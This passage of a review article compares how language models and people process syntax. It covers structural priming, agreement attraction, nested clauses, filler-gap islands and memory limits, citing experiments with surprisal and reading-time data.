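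The same research group then looked for the mechanism in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026). They recorded the internal activity of three Llama models at the verb of a target sentence that followed several primes, and averaged it over ten such texts. Then they added this average to the activity at the verb of a new sentence without primes. In Llama-2 13B, from the 15th of its 40 layers onwards, the added activity shifted the preference towards the structure of the primes for all 22 verbs.

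But the inverse frequency effect did not appear. The activity from primes whose verb favours the prepositional structure pushed the model further towards that structure, the opposite of what learning from error predicts. The researchers found a direction in the activity that corresponded to the size of the error, and changing it shifted the model's preferences as predicted. The activity therefore contained information about the error, but simply adding the activity did not make use of it. The researchers suggest that the added activity resembles lingering activation, and that the inverse frequency effect needs a further process that changes how the model computes. However, they recorded activity only at the verb, and the error may have its effect at a later word.

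In generated text, whether the rarer structure shows more priming depends on how the change is measured. Compared with a prime of the other structure, a matching prime roughly doubled the share of double-object datives (from 4.3% to 9.0%) and raised the share of prepositional ones by about a third (from 19.9% to 27.3%). The rarer double-object structure gained more in relative terms, as it does in people, but less in percentage points. Among the completions in the table that contained a dative, double-object datives made up 22% without a prime, 31% after a double-object prime and 14% after a prepositional prime. Each prime therefore shifted the choice toward its own structure by about 9 points, with no advantage for the rarer one. The evidence that models share this human effect is weaker than for the other two, and it comes mostly from probabilities in larger models.

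### Do models reuse structures more than people do?

None of these experiments put people and models in the same conversation. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) came closer by using 707 English dialogues in which models had rewritten one speaker's lines. A parser broke every line into grammar rules such as "a verb phrase can consist of a verb and a noun phrase". Eberstadt then counted how many rules from the other speaker's last line reappeared in the person's original reply and in the replies of 16 Llama and Gemma models, eight base and eight instruction-tuned.

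Replies from all 16 models shared more grammar rules with the line they were answering than with a random line from another dialogue. The instruction-tuned models reused 19 to 26% of the rules and the base models 14 to 17%. Every instruction-tuned model reused more than people did, but only half of the base models reliably did.

The tuned models lead largely because their replies contain more rules, which gives them more chances to match. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal numbers of different rules, the base models had about 2 to 2.5 times the human odds of reusing a rule. Five of the eight tuned models still reused rules more than people did, but by a smaller margin, and the other three did not differ reliably from people.

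The extra overlap with the real preceding line was larger for rarer rules in all 16 models, which looks like the inverse frequency effect. But a reply usually continues the topic of the line before it, and rare rules may belong to particular topics or phrases, so the overlap could come from the topic rather than the syntax. Eberstadt therefore describes the result as overlap associated with the context and does not call it priming.

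## Do models slip where people do on agreement and long-distance dependencies?

Early words in a sentence constrain later ones. A verb has to agree with its subject even when several words separate them, and a question word such as "what" has to connect with a missing object further on. People keep the earlier word in memory until they need it, but memory sometimes fails, so they overlook certain errors and struggle with some grammatical sentences. A model that predicts words as people do should have trouble in the same places.

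### A verb that agrees with the wrong noun

In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb agrees with "cabinets" although its subject is "key". Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller showed in 1991 that speakers sometimes produce such sentences, and readers tend to overlook the mistake. Readers normally slow down at a verb with the wrong number, but they slow down less if another noun, the distractor, has the same number as the verb. They read "are" faster after "the key to the cabinets" than after "the key to the cabinet", though it is wrong after both. Psychologists call this agreement attraction.

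The usual explanation is that a verb triggers a search of memory. "Are" needs a noun that is both a subject and plural. "Key" is a subject but not plural, and "cabinets" is plural but not a subject, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error. In a correct sentence, the real subject meets both requirements, so a distractor should matter much less.

Using self-paced reading, Matthew Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips found in 2009 that a distractor noun reliably affected reading times only when the sentence was ungrammatical and its subject was singular. A good model of attraction therefore has to show the effect only in that case.

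In early tests, neural networks made agreement errors similar to people's. In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg trained LSTMs to predict a verb's number and found that plural distractor nouns made the networks less accurate. Linzen and Brian Leonard compared such errors with people's in 2018 and found only a partial resemblance. The networks made more errors in sentences with relative clauses, while people made fewer.

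Later studies of transformers mostly reported a good match with people, but they tested only distractors in prepositional phrases, and only the cases where people show attraction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) fills these gaps by running the full set of conditions from the 2009 experiments on 11 base models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. One experiment had 24 sets of sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed…". The other had 48 sets like "The marines who the officer want to promote…", where the subject of "want" is "officer" and the distractor is "marines".

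The table shows what happened at the verb when the distractor differed in number from the subject, compared with when it had the same number. "Easier" means faster reading for people and lower surprisal for models.

| Subject and verb | People | Models, prepositional phrase | Models, relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, correct verb | No effect | Easier in 2 of 11 | Mixed |
| Singular subject, wrong verb | Easier | Easier in all 11 | Easier in 8 of 11 |
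| Plural subject, correct verb | No effect | No effect | Easier in 10 of 11 |
| Plural subject, wrong verb | No effect | Easier in 9 of 11 | Easier in most |

With prepositional phrases, the models came close to the human pattern. A plural distractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits after a singular subject. The corresponding effect after a plural subject was only about 0.4 bits. That smaller effect may not be a departure from human behavior, since two studies of speech production found attraction with plural subjects and few reading experiments have tested for it.

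The models still rarely prefer the wrong verb. After "The slogan on the poster", "were" had about 7.2 bits more surprisal than "was", making it roughly 150 times less probable. After "The slogan on the posters", the difference fell to about 4.9 bits, but "were" was still about 30 times less probable.

With relative clauses, the models no longer matched people. Surprisal fell by about 0.9 bits in three of the four rows, so the drop that resembles human attraction was no larger than the drops that people don't show. The oddest result was for correct verbs after plural subjects. In "The marine who the officers want to promote", any interference from "marine" should raise surprisal at "want", but surprisal fell in 10 models. Results also varied across models, and none reproduced the whole human pattern.

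Each spurious effect is weak evidence on its own, because tests on people are less sensitive than tests on models. At a few milliseconds per bit, an effect of 0.9 bits would be very hard to detect in the 60 people who read the relative-clause sentences. A model has no lapses of attention, and a test over 48 items can pick up very small differences. Von der Malsburg and Padó accept that some of the null results in people may be undetected effects. But low sensitivity can't explain why models from different families predicted effects in opposite directions.

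They consider several causes. One is that the verbs in the relative clauses were harder to predict, with an average surprisal of 11.2 bits even when correct, compared with 5.5 for "was" and "were". If this were the cause, larger models should do better, but the two Gemma-3 models, which include the largest in the study, were among the least human-like. The models may also have picked up attraction from mistakes in their training text, in which case they would copy people's errors without making them for the same reason.

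### Clauses inside clauses

Doubly nested sentences are very hard to follow, as in "The parcel that the courier who the shop sent delivered was heavy", where three subjects come before their three verbs. In 1985 Lyn Frazier reported an observation by Janet Fodor that such sentences seem no worse without the middle verb, as in "The parcel that the courier who the shop sent was heavy". This version is ungrammatical because "the courier" has no verb. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English speakers rate the two versions as equally acceptable.

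German speakers are less susceptible to this missing-verb illusion. German puts the verb at the end of subordinate clauses, so its speakers often encounter several verbs in a row at the end of a sentence, while English speakers seldom do. *The language faculty that wasn't* uses such differences to argue that people's trouble with nested clauses depends on their experience. If a fixed memory limit were the cause, speakers of different languages would need biologically different memories.

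Experience and memory can also work together. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) considers the best current explanation to be one from Richard Futrell and colleagues, in which readers forget some of the short, common words and fill the gaps with whatever is likely in their language. If an English reader loses "who" and fills in "from", the faulty sentence becomes "The parcel that the courier from the shop sent was heavy", which is correct and needs only two verbs. German readers, who know that a subordinate clause ends in a verb, are more likely to notice that one is missing.

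Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, turned this idea into a working model. A small network decides how likely each of the last 20 words is to survive in memory, depending on the word and on how long ago it appeared. The researchers trained it to keep the next word as predictable as possible while retaining only a limited number of words on average. It learned to keep recent words and rare ones. GPT-2 then supplies the knowledge of English needed to guess what the original text was:

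surprisal of word w = −log Σ P(w | c) × P(c | c′)

Here c′ is what remains in memory, and the sum runs over every text c that the reader might have seen. If c′ were the whole text, the formula would reduce to ordinary surprisal.

The model makes an unusual prediction about nouns. About 70% of the time, "the fact" is followed by "that", but for "the report" the figure is about 0.7%. Consider these sentences:

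- "The report was surprising"
- "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient was surprising"
- "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted annoyed the patient was surprising"

In the two longer sentences, a reader with imperfect memory may misremember the words before "was" as "the report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which leaves "was" with no subject. This mistake is less likely with "the fact", so "was" should be easier to read there. In the short sentence, "was" should be harder after "the fact", because a reader expects "that" to come next. GPT-2 with perfect memory predicts only the effect in the short sentence.

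Hahn and colleagues confirmed both predictions with the maze task. Among 100 readers, "was" took about 297 milliseconds longer after "the fact" than after "the report" in the short sentence, but about 166 milliseconds less in the nested sentences. The extra clause in the third sentence slowed people by 217 milliseconds. A second experiment with 200 readers replicated these results. In that experiment, "was" also took 96 milliseconds less when the previous verb was one like "cured", since a report can't cure a patient and so the wrong reconstruction makes no sense.

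People asked to complete fragments such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat…" often supplied too few verbs. In English, Spanish and German, they did this less often when a noun like "fact" replaced "report". The German fragments had an extra outer clause ("Klaus said that…"), because nested clauses are otherwise easier for German speakers.

The model's success depends on which words it forgets and how many it remembers. When every word was equally likely to be lost, it no longer predicted the added difficulty of the extra clause. When it kept an exact window of the latest words, it no longer predicted that "fact" would help. Hahn and colleagues present results for a model that remembers an average of 10 words. With about 17 or more, it behaved like ordinary GPT-2, and with about 4 or fewer, its predictions for the nested sentences were flat.

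### How ordinary models handle nesting

In an earlier study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined LSTMs trained on Italian Wikipedia. By switching off units one at a time, they found that only a few of the 1,300 carried a subject's grammatical number across intervening words. Across 20 networks, removing two units on average was enough to reduce agreement with plural subjects to chance when a singular noun came between subject and verb. Other units also stored number, but updated it with each new noun.

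The researchers reasoned that such a small mechanism could track only one distant subject at a time. In the Italian equivalent of "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network should track "son" until it reaches "avoids", and so fail on the inner verb, "loves", even though "loves" is closer to its own subject, "girl". The network did score below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers who looked for agreement errors also did worse on that verb, but stayed above chance. The study is a rare case in which a discovery about a network predicted where people would have difficulty.

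Larger models now handle double nesting better than people do. Amouyal and colleagues (2025) asked people and models "Who did the student like?" after the sentence "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". People were right 32% of the time, GPT-5 98%, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters 88%, and one of the smallest Gemma models only 20%. Models still have trouble with deeper nesting. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models that answered without reasoning first became steadily less accurate with each added level. From the third level on, they did better when the correct answer was also plausible, which suggests they were relying on which nouns and verbs usually go together.

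Correct answers don't show how difficult the verb is for a model to process. In *STRUCTURALCOST*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with the self-paced reading times of 475 people. They used 60 sets of sentences that varied the material between the subject and the verb, for example between "The violinist" and "leaves the stage". The table gives the added reading time at the verb, relative to a sentence with nothing in between, and the range predicted by the four models for which they could estimate a reliable conversion from bits to milliseconds.

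| Words between subject and verb | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 22 ms | −1.8 to 1.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 49 ms | −2.1 to 0.0 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 93 ms | −1.4 to 2.0 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 14 ms | −3.2 to −0.2 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 63 ms | −0.9 to 1.7 ms |

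The first three rows have the same number of words, so distance alone can't explain the human slowdown. The models' predictions are again far too small, and many have the wrong sign.

The human data are puzzling too, because readers were faster at the main verb after two embedded clauses than after one. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt to the structure within the sentence. The fourth row may have a simpler explanation, since each clause there is complete before "leaves" and readers never have to hold several unfinished clauses in memory. The last row is harder to explain and conflicts with the maze results, where a further nested clause slowed people considerably. Unlike the maze task, self-paced reading doesn't require people to work out the sentence, so some readers may have given up on the hardest ones.

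### Question words and islands

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the word "what" is the object of "devoured", but it comes at the beginning of its clause and leaves a gap after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler. Any number of clauses can separate the filler from the gap, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour". But some structures don't allow a gap inside them when the filler is outside. "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured yesterday" is ungrammatical because the gap is in a relative clause. John Ross named these structures islands in 1967.

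English has about a dozen kinds of syntactic island, which are structures that a question word cannot be moved out of. Many linguists think that children could not learn islands from what they hear, since nobody tells them which questions are impossible, and conclude that part of this knowledge is innate. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) tested whether networks with no built-in grammar could learn islands from text.

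They used a crossed design with four versions of each sentence:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| "what" | I know what the lion devoured yesterday | *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |
| "that" | *I know that the lion devoured yesterday | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |

An asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence. When the object is missing, a model that has learned the dependency should assign higher surprisal to "yesterday" after "that" than after "what". It should assign higher surprisal to "the gazelle" after "what" than after "that", because "what" makes a gap likely. Readers also slow down at a noun where they expected a gap.

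Suppose "yesterday" has a surprisal of 12 bits after "that" and 7 bits after "what" (invented figures), so the filler lowers surprisal by 5 bits. The researchers then put the same gap inside an island, where it is ungrammatical with either word. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) explains that the filler should make no difference there. If "yesterday" now has 12 bits after "that" and 11.5 after "what", the effect has shrunk to half a bit, and the model has nearly stopped predicting a gap in that position. As in the garden-path tests, subtracting one surprisal from the other removes the general difficulty of the structure.

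The first results were mixed. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), JRNN and GRNN learned the basic filler-gap dependency and several island constraints. Both failed on gaps inside subjects. GRNN also failed on embedded questions, and JRNN failed on one kind of complex noun phrase. Wilcox and colleagues later tested a wider range of networks, including transformers, and found that they learned most of the island constraints tested. The researchers take this as evidence that learners don't need innate knowledge of these constraints, though the models trained on at least as much language as a child hears growing up, and often much more.

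Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli had drawn the opposite conclusion from recurrent networks. Their models gave low probabilities to sentences that violated island constraints, but similarly low ones to yes-or-no questions that contain no gap. Chowdhury and Zamparelli inferred that the networks were responding to complexity and position. Wilcox and colleagues object that the probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide to its grammaticality. In their own tests, some islands had an effect even when compared with equally complex structures that are not islands.

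Norwegian allows gaps inside embedded questions, while English does not. This makes Norwegian a better test of whether networks treat embedded questions as islands only because they lose track of the filler in complicated sentences. If that were the reason, they would do the same in Norwegian. Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues trained LSTMs on Norwegian and reported in 2023 that the networks learned to expect gaps in embedded questions. The training language therefore influenced what the networks treated as an island.

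Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir argued in 2024 that networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears fail on some harder dependencies. In "I know which report Ann filed without reading", for example, "which report" is the object of both "filed" and "reading", and the gap after "reading" is possible only because there is one after "filed". One of the networks improved considerably after they added examples of such sentences to its training text. They took this as a sign that ordinary language has too few examples to learn from, which would support the case for innate knowledge. A much larger model's success would not settle the question about children, because it is trained on many more examples.

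### Is the models' memory too good?

Distractors and nested clauses affect models, but often much less than they affect people. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the difference partly to memory. A transformer's stored states for earlier words don't fade, while people have to retrieve those words from a memory that decays and confuses similar items.

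Models and people differ most clearly on repeated text. When a passage appears twice, a model predicts the second copy almost perfectly, but people don't speed up nearly as much as that would suggest. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found that surprisals on a second reading were near zero and did not predict reading times.

Oh and Linzen also cite a study in which transformers made far fewer attraction errors than people. Amouyal and colleagues found a similar gap with questions about confusable nouns. After "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", people correctly denied that the barber had climbed it only 37% of the time, while GPT-5 did so every time. Oh and Linzen suggest that models' perfect memory might also explain their small garden-path effects. But limiting the number of parses in a model did little to enlarge those effects, so memory for earlier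 words is a better explanation for attraction and nested clauses than for garden paths.

One remedy is to build a network that has to search its memory as people are thought to. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that each look up earlier words in their own way, so it makes 144 searches for every word. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, trained a recurrent network with a single head on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They could then measure how often the verb "finds" its subject:

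share = attention to the subject / (attention to the subject + attention to the distractor)

They used sentences from a human experiment that varied meaning as well as number. "The drawer with the knife cuts" is absurd, but people accept it more often than "The drawer with the handle cuts", because a knife can cut. Distractors that matched the verb in number or meaning lowered the share in the network, and the effects added up when one noun matched in both, as in people. With no misleading distractor, however, the share was only 53 to 56%, while people rejected 75 to 90% of those sentences. GPT-2's surprisals showed the same pattern, so the memory limit was not needed to get the direction of the effects. The single head adds a mechanism that resembles the psychological theory and can be inspected in one place.

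It is less clear that restricting memory improves predictions of reading times in general. Several studies had found that transformers predict them better when they give more weight to recent words or have access to only a few of them. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared such limits under the same conditions in *Beyond Static and Linear*. They trained small transformers of two sizes on three text collections, from 10 million to 2 billion tokens, and tested them on six English reading datasets.

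One type of limit depends on distance. It subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with the number of tokens between two words:

score = match between the words − m × distance

Another cuts off attention after two, three or five tokens in each layer. In a third type, the penalty depends on the words in between, which is closer to the idea that similar nouns interfere with one another.

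No limit significantly improved the fit to reading times over the unrestricted model, and the fixed cutoffs made it significantly worse. The distance penalty fit better than the unrestricted model in only two of six settings. Limits that depend on the intervening words fit best in five of the six, but these differences were too small to be reliable. Gradually relaxing one such limit during training improved performance on a test of grammar but not the fit to reading times.

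These data come mostly from ordinary text, which rarely strains memory, so they can hide how poorly models predict reading times when memory is strained. Nusbaumer and colleagues found that, over every word of their sentences, the surprisals of all their models correlated with reading times at 0.51 to 0.53, even those of simple models that use only a few words of context. At the main verb, four words after its subject, the correlations fell to between 0.31 and 0.39 for the neural networks and to about 0.15 for the simple models. When nine words separated the subject and verb, the highest correlation (0.41) came from the smallest version of Mamba, a network that compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size. But in the table of predicted delays, this model's predictions were no closer to the human delays than those of the other three models.
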